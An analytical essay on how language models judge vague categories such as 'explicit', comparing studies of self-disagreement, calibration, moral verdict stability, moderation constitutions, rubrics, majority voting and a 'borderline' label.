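Llama had the fewest boundary cases and the worst calibration. Gondil attributes the low count to Llama's habit of predicting refusal, but the count depends on what the model did, not what it predicted. A simpler interpretation is that Llama behaved consistently and predicted its own behaviour badly. If so, Llama is another example of miscalibration without much self-disagreement.

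Predictions were less accurate on boundary cases, where the models were right between 56% and 79% of the time. This drop alone doesn't show poor self-knowledge. If a model refuses two wordings out of three and can't predict which two, it can do no better than predict refusal every time, which is right 67% of the time. A well-calibrated model would report low confidence in those predictions, but GPT-5.2 gave the highest confidence rating to 80% of all its wrong predictions.

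Each model had at most one request with a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. Gondil concludes that models are rarely undecided and that their behaviour changes sharply from compliance to refusal. But with one response to each of three wordings, the only possible refusal rates are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%, so the 40–60% range would be empty even if the models had decided by tossing a coin. A request with a true refusal rate of 50% would show up as 33% or 67% three times out of four, and would look like a clear case, at 0% or 100%, the rest of the time. Running each wording 20 times would show whether the middle is really empty. It would also separate the effect of rewording from ordinary variation between runs, which this design can't do.

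A model could also predict its refusals well without special knowledge of itself, because most AI systems refuse the same flagrant requests. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, checked for this in nine tests of other behaviours, such as giving up a correct answer when a user objects. When models saw the test questions, their predictions of their own behaviour had an average correlation of 0.24 with what they did, compared with 0.28 for their predictions about "capable AI agents in general".

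*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence of self-knowledge. Across four tasks, models predicted their own outputs better on average than other models did. One task used ethical dilemmas that had divided three model judges, so it comes closer to testing borderline cases. GPT-5.2 predicted, without reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to its later choices than its immediate answers were. Training can also help. In *Looking Inward* (2024), training Llama 70B to predict its own behaviour cut its calibration error on one task from 23.0 to 8.7.

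Refusals are also an incomplete test of vagueness, because a model may predict exactly how often it will refuse a request without classifying the request as harmful or harmless.

### Which results would indicate miscalibration?

A flip rate has to be compared with something, such as how people split on the same items, before it can be used to judge whether a model is miscalibrated. To make that comparison, one would run the model many times on each item, ask a large group of people for their verdicts, and compare how often the model and the people say the item belongs to the category. The group has to be large because five raters will all agree by chance on about 6% of items that divide the population evenly.

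A model calibrated to the human split should flip more often on scenes that divide people more, at about the rate at which two people disagree. If it says "explicit" on only 60% of runs for a scene that 95% of people call explicit, and does the same on many similar scenes, it is underconfident and flips too often. If it says "explicit" on every run for scenes that divide people evenly, it is overconfident and flips too rarely. A model that flips equally often on every rung of the film ladder is also miscalibrated, even if its average share of yes verdicts matches people's.

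Where an official label exists, a model is calibrated if the labels it gives a probability of 0.6 are right about 60% of the time, and flips on those items are not a sign of a fault. A model is calibrated about its own behaviour if it accurately predicts how often it will flip. A model that predicts an even split and then produces one meets this standard, even if its verdicts are inconvenient for a moderator.

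It also matters whether a correction works on new items and wordings. If dividing the scores by a number fitted on half of the items also fixes the probabilities on the other half, as it largely did for Hu's models, the fault was miscalibration. But no single correction could fix OLMo's probabilities for the moral actions in both versions of the question, because most of the harmless actions fell on one side of the line in one version and on the other side when the letters were swapped.

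## Does self-disagreement show that a model has no settled standard?

OLMo's verdicts flipped when the answer letters were swapped. Flips like these suggest that a model may have no settled standard, meaning no stable basis for drawing the line. But they can't establish this alone, because at least four different states of the model could produce them.

### Four states behind the same flips

A model may have no standard for the middle of the ladder. Such a model would label the first and twelfth rungs correctly, but its labels for the rungs in between would depend on things unrelated to the scene, such as which option the prompt lists first.

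A model may also have several competing standards. It might classify by nudity on some runs and by sexual purpose on others, though either standard would give consistent answers if the model used it every time.

A model that disagrees with itself may still have one standard but apply it with some random error, so that small misreadings of a scene change its verdict when the scene is close to the threshold.

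Lastly, the model may have one standard that leaves some cases open. Suppose that under this standard full nudity is "explicit" and a kiss is not, but the standard doesn't settle whether a scene of two people under a sheet is. If the prompt allows only a yes or a no, something other than the standard has to determine the answer.

The table shows what each state predicts.

| State | Same prompt repeated | Question reworded | Two scenes compared | Scene made slightly milder |
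|---|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | Mixed or arbitrary labels in the middle | Labels move in no consistent direction | No reliable order among middle rungs | "Explicit" may become more or less common |
| Competing standards | Mixed labels where the standards conflict | Wordings that favour different standards give sets of explicit scenes that cross | Reliable on the ladder, split on scenes of different kinds | Matters only on runs that use the affected standard |
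| One standard with noise | Mixed labels near the threshold | No more flips than on reruns, or a shift in one direction | Reliable, especially for scenes far apart | "Explicit" becomes less common by a predictable amount |
| One standard, case open | Mixed or arbitrary labels within a band, but a steady "borderline" if the prompt allows it | The same scenes stay in the band | Reliable on the ladder, perhaps not elsewhere | Little effect until the scene leaves the band |

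Repeating the prompt provides little evidence, because all four states allow mixed labels in the middle. A more useful test is to have the model compare scenes. A model with no standard for the middle should be unable to pick the more explicit of the sixth and eighth rungs, while a model with a standard could do so reliably even if it labeled each one inconsistently.

Making a scene slightly milder can help show whether a model's answers split because of noise around a settled threshold or because its standard leaves the case open. If the cause is noise and the response curve has a steepness of 2, moving a scene from the threshold to a quarter of a rung below it should lower the share of "explicit" answers from 50% to 38%. About 300 runs of each version would usually be enough to detect that difference. If the standard leaves the case open, the share might not change.

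People's preferences raise a similar problem because they can change over very short periods. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) considers whether these changes could be random fluctuations around a complete set of preferences. It points out that preferences also change systematically with how the options are presented, which random fluctuation would not explain. Systematic changes in a model's answers when a question is reworded likewise count against pure noise, although a wording that only moves the model's threshold would also produce them.

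### The small-improvement test

Philosophers have a test for whether two options that seem evenly matched are exactly equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of someone who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a small improvement to the legal career, such as slightly higher pay, would make it better than the musical one. It doesn't seem to, so the original careers were not equally good.

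The philosopher Ruth Chang calls this the small-improvement argument. It has three premises: A is neither better nor worse than B, a slightly improved A is better than A, and the improved A is still not better than B. Together they imply that A and B are not equal either. Messerli and Reuter found this pattern of judgments in most people facing hard choices.

We can try this on a model by comparing the seventh rung of the ladder with the life-drawing class, which has more nudity and no sexual purpose. Suppose we repeatedly ask the model which is more explicit, and it picks each half the time. We then make the seventh rung slightly milder, for example by having the camera turn away a second earlier, and check that the model rates the new version as milder than the old one. If the original scenes were exactly tied, the model should now pick the life-drawing class as more explicit.

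A model that makes random errors won't give the same answer every time, so the prediction has to allow for noise. If the model places all three scenes on one scale with the same kind of noise in every comparison, the log-odds add up:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(L > S^-) = \operatorname{logit} P(L > S) + \operatorname{logit} P(S > S^-)$$

Here L is the life-drawing class, S is the seventh rung, S⁻ is its milder version, ">" means the model calls the first scene more explicit, and "logit" means log-odds. If the model ranks L above S on 50% of runs and S above S⁻ on 90%, it should rank L above S⁻ on 90%. If it ranks L above S⁻ only about half the time, L and S were not simply tied on one scale.

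However, two versions of the same scene are easier to compare than two different scenes, because the model may misread both versions in the same way, so the errors cancel. Even if the model uses one scale, L might therefore beat S⁻ on only 60% of runs. Making the seventh rung milder in several steps would help show whether the model uses one scale. If it does, L's share of wins should rise steadily, but if it switches between judging by nudity and judging by sexual purpose, L's share should stay near half until the seventh rung has lost most of its sexual content.

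Asking about nudity and sexual purpose separately would also help. According to Chang's *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013), a comparison always needs a "covering consideration", the respect in which one thing is better than another. "Explicit" may cover several considerations at once. If the model answers both narrower questions consistently and varies only in its answers about "explicit", the inconsistency comes from how it combines the two considerations.

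A persistent split still wouldn't show which state the model is in. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) lists three familiar explanations of hard comparisons: one option is better or they are equal, but we can't tell which; no comparison holds; or "better" is vague and the options are a borderline case. It adds a fourth, that the options are "on a par", as Mozart and Michelangelo may be in creativity. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the small-improvement test can't distinguish incomparable options from a vague comparison. We would expect a vague comparison with a word like "explicit", so the test can rule out an exact tie but can't show that a model has no standard.

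One account of parity fits the permissive theories of vagueness described earlier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wlodek Rabinowicz holds that two options are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. On this account, a model that split evenly between two scenes that are on a par would not be making a mistake.

### Do moral verdicts hold still?

The best evidence on whether models' value judgments are stable comes from moral dilemmas. In their main experiment, van Nuenen and Sachdeva used 2,939 quarrels posted to an online forum in early 2025. Four models decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. Another model then rewrote each quarrel in eleven ways, and the four models judged the new versions, giving about 129,000 verdicts. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten quarrels and found the central conflict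 intact in all 100.

Surface edits changed a trivial detail, removed a sentence or added an irrelevant one. Other edits retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's usual language. The table compares how often the edits flipped the answer with how often three identical runs disagreed.

| Model | Three identical runs | Surface edits | New point of view |
|---|---|---|---|
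| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |

The researchers conclude that surface edits have little effect beyond the models' ordinary noise. The effect may be slightly larger than that, because the first column counts any disagreement among three runs, while the others compare one new verdict with the majority of those three. For a model that gives one of two verdicts 90% of the time, the first measure would be 27%, as calculated earlier, and the second only 12%, even if the edits had no effect.

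The changes in point of view had a clearly larger and systematic effect, moving verdicts away from blaming one party and towards blaming everyone or no one. This shift is hard to explain as noise around one fixed standard, but competing standards would explain it if the forum's style prompts a model to look for a culprit and a neutral retelling doesn't. The narrator's viewpoint was probably not the main cause, though, because the first-person retellings kept it and still changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for third-person retellings. The researchers also adapted the instructions to each format, which may account for some of the changed verdicts.

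The models changed their verdicts most often when blame was unclear. Across all the edits, verdicts that no one was at fault changed 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts against the other party. In one quarrel, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which made her anxious. Three of the four models said no one was at fault. When the story ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, three of the four blamed him. The new ending was meant to help him, but it also made him sound less willing to listen, so the models may have been responding to evidence about his attitude.

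Newer models can answer repeated questions more consistently, yet their answers can still depend on wording. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) repeated identical moral questions after several days or weeks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time, a Claude Haiku model 97.5%, and a third model, Luna, 85.6%. The study also reversed each question so that "yes" meant what "no" had meant. Different ways of reversing the question changed how far the answers leaned towards one side, by at least about ten times the average shift between repeats.

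Some results point to more stability. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini rank outcomes by preference in seven languages, and again with changes to spelling, spacing and punctuation. The rankings were highly correlated. This is good evidence that the models' preferences have some overall structure, but two rankings can be highly correlated even if many closely ranked outcomes swap places. Borderline cases usually involve comparing things that are closely ranked or hard to rank at all.

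Sensitivity to irrelevant details wouldn't show that a model has no values either, unless we would say the same of people. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) cites experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. Some philosophers and psychologists infer from such results that stable character traits explain little of what people do. Their critics question the experiments, or reply that a trait can be real and still depend on the situation.

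### Is boundary disagreement a defect or humility?

Rhodes argues that the models' disagreement about which rules need a judge is "a bug, not humility". The models gave confident labels, leaned in different directions, failed only in the middle of the task, and changed their labels when a condition was reworded. Rhodes reasons that if they were responding to unclear cases, they would have hedged, leaned in no particular direction, done worse throughout the task, and each drawn the line in the same place after rewording.

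The confident labels show very little, because the instructions forbade hedging. A model that treated a condition as open had to give the same kind of answer as one that was certain. Models withhold verdicts more often when they are allowed to. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva showed models a quarrel without asking them to judge it, 21% of the replies gave no verdict, compared with 2% or less under two prompts that asked for one. The difference may partly reflect a habit of giving friendly advice, but a forced choice would also hide real doubt.

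Offering a third option would be a better test, though not a perfect one. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) let models answer that there was not enough information to decide. On one task, this option helped Gemini 2.5 Pro spot questions without an answer, but it also led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose it when there was an answer.

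We would expect competent judges with different thresholds to lean differently. In Rhodes's regulatory texts, Llama labelled 145 of 231 conditions as ones a fixed check could settle, while GPT-4o labelled only 41 that way. All but two of GPT-4o's 41 were also among Llama's 145. If the two models had labelled independently, about 15 of the 41 would have fallen outside Llama's set. By the nesting test, the models differed mainly in how strict they were, and being stricter than another judge doesn't mean lacking a standard.

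However, a fixed difference in strictness can't explain the results for the credit agent's own rules. GPT-4o accepted 62 of the 73 conditions in those rules, while Llama accepted only 48, nearly all of which GPT-4o also accepted. Rhodes suggests that these rules look mechanical because they name data fields, such as "customer_consent_logged". If GPT-4o gives more weight to such names than Llama does, its criterion is poor, but it may apply that criterion consistently.

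It is also less certain that the models erred in opposite directions. A language model supplied the "correct" labels for the regulatory texts. When a person sorted 53 FINRA rules instead, all the models leaned towards saying that a rule needed a judge. Rhodes attributes the difference to using whole rules, which a fixed check can rarely settle.

The four models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, with kappas of 0.92 to 0.99, and much less on the regulatory texts, with kappas of 0.20 to 0.50. This pattern doesn't count against humility, because doubt that tracks the difficulty of the cases should appear only in borderline cases. The errors of any noisy threshold should also appear only there. The way the groups were formed also favours this result, because a condition counted as borderline if the models disagreed about it, and such conditions are more likely to lie close to a model's own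 threshold.

Flips under rewording are the best evidence of the four, since they show one model contradicting itself. But Llama showed no clear excess of flips on borderline conditions under either kind of rewording, although Rhodes says that every model became unstable under at least one.

Even for Claude Opus and GPT-4o, self-disagreement does not show that the model has no settled standard. Rhodes writes that a label that changes under restatement "is not a reading of that predicate". But a bathroom scale that shows 69.9 or 70.1 kg, depending on where you put your feet, is still reading your weight, even though its readings fall on both sides of a 70 kg limit. The flips do show that these models' labels on borderline conditions are unreliable, which is a practical defect whatever the cause.

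Rhodes accepts that some conditions are "genuinely grey", with no fact for the models to get wrong, but argues that a single model's confident label for such a condition is meaningless. That seems like good advice for anyone building a checker, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that the models are malfunctioning. A careful person forced to label a grey condition would also produce a label that means little.

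### Steady verdicts from a poor standard

Steady verdicts don't prove that a model has a good standard, either. Rhodes tested this in a later part of the same paper, using a system in which a model reads facts from a record of the credit agent's actions and a program applies the rule to them. The model read each of 12 records five times at temperature 1. One might expect the readings to vary more for conditions that need judgment, and Rhodes tried to use the steadiness of the readings to tell these conditions from those that don't.

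The steadiness of the model's readings was no better than chance at separating conditions that a fixed check could settle from those that needed judgment. Rhodes summarised the readings in ten ways, and the scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.48, where 0.5 is chance. The readings never varied for nine of the 13 conditions that a fixed check could settle and for five of the seven that needed judgment. One of those five was whether the agent had given advice about restructuring a debt.

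Twenty conditions are too few to rule out a moderately useful signal, and they were not a random sample. Rhodes also notes that the fixed output format may have made the readings almost identical at any temperature, in which case the test could not have found a difference. Still, the restructuring example shows that a model can answer a question of judgment identically every time.

Training can make a model more consistent without making its judgments better. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model to argue about moral questions, using rewards that the model itself supplied. On highly ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order of the two options changed 14.3% of the model's verdicts before training and 6.6% after. But the model still sided with whoever was telling the story about as often (45.3% of the time before training and 44.0% after), even when the two parties to a quarrel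 each told their own side.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt of the untrained model reduced order flips further. With arbitrary examples, order changed 4.3% of verdicts, but the model sided with the narrator slightly more often, at 48.8%. Examples chosen for the purpose lowered these figures to 2.1% and 26.8%. A developer who measured only order flips would have judged both sets of examples successful.

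A consistent error can also be large. The Llama judge in Tiwari's study nearly always repeated its scores exactly, but those scores averaged 23 points higher than people's on a 100-point scale.

Hosseini and colleagues' bundle comparisons show how a model can answer consistently because it has added a rule of its own. Suppose someone ranks four items from a, the best, to d, the worst, and we ask whether they would rather have a and d or b and c. The ranking doesn't settle this, because the first pair has both the best item and the worst. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, nearly always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when it held only that item and the other bundle held 20. They seldom mentioned that this was an assumption.

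The models in this experiment had a settled standard that nobody had given them, and some people would probably take the 20 items. The questions were open because information was missing, which is different from vagueness. Still, the result suggests that a model could settle borderline scenes by a similar unstated rule, such as counting any nudity as explicit, and would then look perfectly consistent.

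### When one steady answer is the harm

Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a consistent answer can also be harmful. They use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model settles on one of a word's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally work out how to use the word. They apply the term to vague words as well as ambiguous ones. For example, a model screening a school library for descriptions of sex acts might answer "yes" or "no" for the Bible. Either answer hides that the book is a borderline case and the reasons on each side.

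On this view, agreement among models may be worse than disagreement. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which several judge models applied the written principles that Anthropic uses to train its models. The judges disagreed on 85% of scenarios about what counts as humanity's benefit. The researchers who ran the experiment treated the disagreement as a fault to remove by refining the rules. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that reasonable people disagree about this too. They add that if every judge had given the same answer, the choice would still have been made without anyone accountable for it, and would have been harder to notice.

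The argument's proponents acknowledge some of its limits. They accept that a model often has to pick one meaning to be useful, and they object only when doing so causes some harm, such as hiding a value judgment or taking a decision away from the people who should make it. A platform that announces a rule that any nudity counts as "explicit" also closes an open question, but users can see the rule and argue against it. The objection is much stronger when the rule exists only in a model's behavior.

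Self-disagreement does not solve this problem. A librarian who asks about the Bible once gets one confident label, whether the model would give that label on every run or on only half of them. The librarian would have to repeat the question and compare the answers to find any disagreement.

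## Do better definitions, examples or votes settle the boundary?

An obvious way to stop a model from giving inconsistent answers is to tell it more exactly where the boundary lies. Lawmakers face a similar choice about how exact to be, since they can set a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, or a standard, such as a ban on driving unreasonably fast. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) explains that lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court decides afterwards what a standard required, such as which speeds were unreasonable.

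Rules and standards both have drawbacks at the boundary. Suppose a platform adopts the rule that any scene with more than three seconds of nudity is explicit. Two moderators with a stopwatch will nearly always agree, but a long scene of a nude model in a life-drawing class counts as explicit and a sexual scene between two clothed adults doesn't. If the platform wanted to shield children from sexual content, the rule gets both scenes wrong. A standard such as "too sexual for children" can handle both, but moderators will apply it differently near the boundary, and so will one moderator on different days. Rules take more work to write than standards but less work to apply, so a rule is usually better for a question that comes up millions of times.

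In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued against trying to settle every case in advance. Nobody can foresee them all, so a rule that leaves nothing open also decides cases its drafters never considered. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but its drafters may not have thought about a child's electric toy car.

Kaplow points out that a definition's length is separate from whether it works as a rule or a standard. A three-hundred-line definition still works as a standard wherever it depends on a word like "severe", because someone has to decide what the word means for each post.

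Courts can work with standards partly because appeals and precedents limit how judges interpret them. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* that models applying written principles have no such limits. In their experiment on Anthropic's principles, described earlier, five models judged whether chatbot responses complied with 56 rules. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations.

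On the five most contested rules, disagreement usually fell when the researchers told every model to interpret the rule the same way, for instance narrowly or according to its purpose. Their measure of disagreement doesn't correct for chance agreement, though, so some of the drop could come from an interpretation under which nearly every response complies.

### Three hundred lines on harassment

Most moderation systems define each category of harmful content in a sentence or two. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, replaced these definitions with long documents they call constitutions. The one for harassment has more than 300 lines. A conversation counts as harassment only if it involves a real target, hostile personal intent, and behaviour that is sustained, coordinated or threatening. The document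 also contains exceptions, worked examples and rulings on past disputes.

Six models labelled 1,200 real ChatGPT conversations in each of three categories, once with a one-paragraph definition and once with the constitution. The researchers weighted the results to match ordinary traffic, in which harmful conversations are rare. The table shows some of the results for whether the user intended harm, measured as disagreements with Claude Opus 4.6 per 1,000 conversations.

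| Model | Category | Paragraph | Constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Harassment | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Harassment | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Non-violent crime | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Hate speech | 5.6 | 2.2 |

The top row shows the largest reduction, about 57-fold, but that figure is rough because the 0.4 has a margin of error of 0.3. Disagreement fell in all 30 comparisons, though in one it fell only by a factor of 1.5.

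Some of the improvement may have come from the models flagging fewer conversations. Under the harassment constitution, a model should flag a conversation only if it unambiguously meets all three conditions, and as few as 16 of the sampled conversations counted as harassment. Kappa or alpha would have shown whether the models also agreed better about which conversations to flag.

Each model labelled each conversation only once per definition, so the study didn't measure self-disagreement. But disagreement between two models does put a limit on it. If they say yes to an item with probabilities p and q, and their answers are independent, the chance that they differ is

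$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = \frac{2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)}{2} + (p-q)^2$$

The fraction is the average of the two models' self-disagreement, and the last term can't be negative. So if two models differ on 1 conversation in 1,000, their average self-disagreement on the same conversations is at most 1 in 1,000. This is good evidence that models with a constitution rarely disagree with themselves on ordinary conversations. It doesn't show how they behave on the few borderline ones, where Berlin and Swanda warn that a model can still give different labels on different runs.

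The three strongest models still disagreed 191 times under the constitutions. The researchers read a sample of these cases and found that most were truly ambiguous. Typically, each model relied on a different provision of the same document, such as one covering slurs and another exempting educational discussion. Every added exception creates another place where provisions can conflict, so a longer definition removes some borderline cases and creates others.

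Consistency also didn't guarantee a sensible boundary. On a set of test requests, the first version of the harassment constitution missed 65% of those that people labelled as harassment. Of the 26 missed requests, 17 asked for made-up defamatory claims about named politicians, which that version missed because it excluded political criticism. Models could have agreed on all 17 and still contradicted the human labels. After several rounds of revision, the share missed fell to 48%. The F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harassing requests flagged, rose from 0.47 to 0.65.

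### Clarifying a codebook

In one of Nakamura and colleagues' political science tasks, three human coders decided whether a text concerned an adversary's domestic politics. They agreed poorly, with an alpha of about 0.27. The researchers then wrote a new codebook with a clearer definition, explicit rules about what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. When the coders labelled the same texts again, their alpha rose to 0.64.

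The three coders had also revised the codebook themselves, and writing it may have brought their views together in ways that reading it would not. The models had no part in the revision, yet most of the recent ones also moved closer to the human coders, and several reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with them. Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B got worse, perhaps because small models struggle to apply long instructions.

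This result covers only one task, but the measure corrects for chance, so fewer yes labels alone can't explain the improvement. The researchers also warn that a codebook requiring a "no" for every unclear text would increase agreement, but the labels might no longer measure the concept.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

Rhodes found something similar when testing a longer rubric in the rule-sorting experiment, where models decided whether settling a condition required a judge or only a fixed check. The new rubric added a four-step procedure, five rules for boundary cases and eight worked examples. The share of conditions on which the four models disagreed fell from 65% to 34% for the EU AI Act and from 52% to 32% for the FINRA guidance.

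Across the two sets of texts, 71 conditions went from disputed to unanimous, but the unanimous label was right for only 57.7% of them. The models' earlier majority vote was right for 49.3% of the same conditions, and answering "a fixed check can settle it" every time would have been right for 74.6%. In all but one of the 30 errors, the models labeled a condition as needing a judge when supposedly a fixed check could settle it. The rubric seems to have made the models more cautious without making them much better at telling the two kinds apart.

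Rhodes then replaced the eight examples with eight others that were also correct, and left the rest of the rubric unchanged. With these examples, the new agreement was right 75.9% of the time. The models settled different sets of conditions under the two versions, with an overlap of 63% (the number settled under both, divided by the number settled under either), so some of the difference in accuracy may come from the conditions themselves. Anyone who writes a rubric has to choose examples, and these results suggest that an arbitrary choice can affect which borderline cases the models settle.

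On the credit agent's own rules, the models disagreed on 33% of conditions with both the shorter and the longer rubric, although twelve conditions became disputed and twelve others became unanimous under the longer one.

### Who decides which answer is right?

These studies reach different conclusions partly because they measure different things. Suppose one model sets the threshold for "explicit" at the sixth rung of the film ladder and another sets it at the eighth, while the platform wants it at the seventh. A new definition that moved both models to the fourth rung would end their disagreement, but each would then be three rungs from the platform's threshold instead of one.

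They also differ in who decides what is right. A company can define harassment for its own purposes, and a label that follows its definition is correct by the company's standard, even though the definition may be unwise. In Berlin and Swanda's study, three of four annotators declined to flag a request for help downloading a copyrighted film for free, although the constitution they were asked to apply lists piracy as a non-violent crime. The researchers count this as a mistake by the annotators, since the task was to apply the document. The annotators' verdicts would count for more as evidence of what people ordinarily mean by "crime".

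Rubric writers have less freedom in Rhodes's task. A few lines of code either can or can't check that a company has kept its logs for twenty-four months, however the rubric defines "needs a judge", so a rubric can lead every model to the same wrong answer. However, a language model supplied Rhodes's "correct" labels, and if it was too quick to say that code could settle a condition, some of the 30 errors may have been its own. Rhodes considers this unlikely, but labels from several people would be a better test.

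A researcher's codebook falls in between. Nakamura and colleagues could decide how to treat mixed cases, but if they had moved too far from the original concept, they could no longer have used their labels to answer the original question.

### Learning from past cases

A platform can show the model past decisions instead of writing a fuller definition. Majumdar and colleagues compared the two methods on Bluesky posts. On randomly chosen posts, their best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 score of 0.60 with the full written policy and 0.59 with ten typical examples of each label instead. The examples cost about three times as much to process, and most of the open models did better with the written policy.

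Near the boundary, the most similar past cases did worse as examples than typical ones because the models began to flag too much, possibly because of how the examples were chosen. The similar cases were all posts that Bluesky had labelled, while the harmless examples came from a separate collection of posts by news media, universities and other organisations. Examples have to come from both sides of a boundary to show where it lies. If a model is given a borderline joke with ten similar jokes labelled "rude" and none that Bluesky left alone, it will probably flag the joke.

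Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) took the idea further in *CaseLaw* by using past cases to determine the verdict. They built the system for RedNote, a Chinese social network, and tested it on posts that set men and women against each other. Experts had sorted these posts into four levels of risk.

CaseLaw uses a model called NoteCap to turn each post into a structured summary, which keeps the phrases most likely to matter and adds the main claim, the topic and the style of expression. Another model converts the summary into a list of numbers, so that similar posts have similar lists. The system then finds the 16 closest cases in a library of 40,000. Each stored case has its own similarity threshold, which is higher if the case's warning signs are subtle. A case gets a vote only if the new post meets its threshold, and the post receives the label with the most votes. If no case qualifies, the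 post goes to a person.

When the policy changes, the platform relabels the affected cases and does not change the models. In the test, new exemptions changed the right label for 20% of posts. CaseLaw's average recall, the share of posts at each risk level that it labelled correctly, fell only from 83.9% to 82.8%. A model fine-tuned on the same task fell from 76.6% to 65.6%, which suggests that nobody had retrained it on the new labels. The comparison therefore shows the value of up-to-date labels as well as precedent. Relabelling also took work, since about 8,000 of the 10,000 posts whose labels changed were presumably in the library.

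When the system processed each post five times using NoteCap's summaries, it found the same five closest cases every time. When GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the summaries, the closest cases changed for 11.6% of safe posts and 7.6% of unsafe ones. The remaining steps are a search and a count, so they add little or no randomness. But the researchers did not test reworded posts, and a small edit could still bring up different cases.

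If an expert labelled a borderline post more or less at random, that label influences every similar post until someone changes it. CaseLaw also refers unfamiliar posts to people, rather than close calls. A post with nine votes for "low risk" and seven for "safe" is labelled "low risk" without review, although a split like that probably indicates a borderline case.

### What votes can do

A simpler remedy is to ask the model several times and use the majority answer. With eleven independent runs, each with probability p of saying yes, the probability of a yes majority is

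$$P_{\text{maj}} = \sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{11-k}$$

If p is 0.6, the majority verdict is yes about 75% of the time. Two separate majorities then differ about 37% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25), compared with 48% for two single verdicts. The table shows the chance that two verdicts differ for other values of p.

| Probability of yes | Single verdicts | Majorities of 3 | Majorities of 11 |
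|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 48% | 46% | 37% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 34% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 32% | 19% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 5% | 0.1% |

Voting works best on items where the model clearly leans one way. If the model gives one answer 60% of the time, reducing disagreement to 5% would take about 90 votes. At 55% it would take nearly 400, and at exactly 50% adding votes doesn't help.

On the film ladder, with a steepness of 2, the probability of a yes rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over about two rungs for single verdicts and about three quarters of a rung for the majority of eleven verdicts. Majority voting makes the unstable band much narrower but leaves its centre in the same place, because the majority is equally likely to be yes or no wherever a single verdict is.

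Voting can also move a model's answers further from people's judgments when its threshold is bad. Suppose a model calls a scene explicit on 60% of runs, while 80% of people say it isn't. The majority answer from eleven runs will be "explicit" 75% of the time.

The operator can raise the threshold by requiring more than a simple majority. Requiring eight votes out of eleven for "explicit" raises it by about a third of a rung. But the operator has to choose that number, and the votes are no basis for preferring eight to six or ten.

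Repeated votes also don't correct for the wording of the question. If three wordings put the threshold on the sixth, seventh and eighth rungs, many votes under any one wording will settle on that wording's threshold. A majority across all three would put it on the seventh, which is a reasonable compromise but still depends on which wordings were chosen.

### A third label

An operator could let the model answer "borderline" instead of trying to remove the unstable band. This may produce more flips, because the ladder now has two thresholds. Suppose the model changes from "not explicit" to "borderline" at the sixth rung and from "borderline" to "explicit" at the eighth, again with a steepness of 2. The table compares this with a single threshold at the seventh rung.

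| Rung | Two labels: runs differ | Three labels: runs differ | Three labels: one says "explicit" and the other "not explicit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 21% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 21% | 52% | 2% |
| 7 | 50% | 39% | 3% |

The eighth rung mirrors the sixth, and the ninth mirrors the fifth. Two runs now differ more often on most rungs near the boundary, but they rarely contradict each other outright. Whether this is an improvement depends on how the platform treats borderline items. If it removes them along with the explicit ones, it has only moved the threshold down to the sixth rung.

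A researcher who only wants to know how common explicit scenes are may not need to settle the borderline ones. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range, counting every ambiguous item first as a no and then as a yes. If 300 of 1,000 scenes are clearly explicit and another 100 are borderline, the share of explicit scenes is between 30% and 40%. But the range becomes too wide to be useful if many items are ambiguous.

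The label "borderline" also has vague edges, a problem philosophers call higher-order vagueness. *Higher-Order Vagueness* (Bolton, 2018) explains it with a new version of the heap paradox. Suppose some piles of sand are neither definitely heaps nor definitely not heaps. It seems that removing one grain couldn't turn a definite heap into something that isn't definitely a heap, but repeating this step leads to the conclusion that a single grain is definitely a heap. If we add another label between "definite" and "borderline", the same problem arises for that label.

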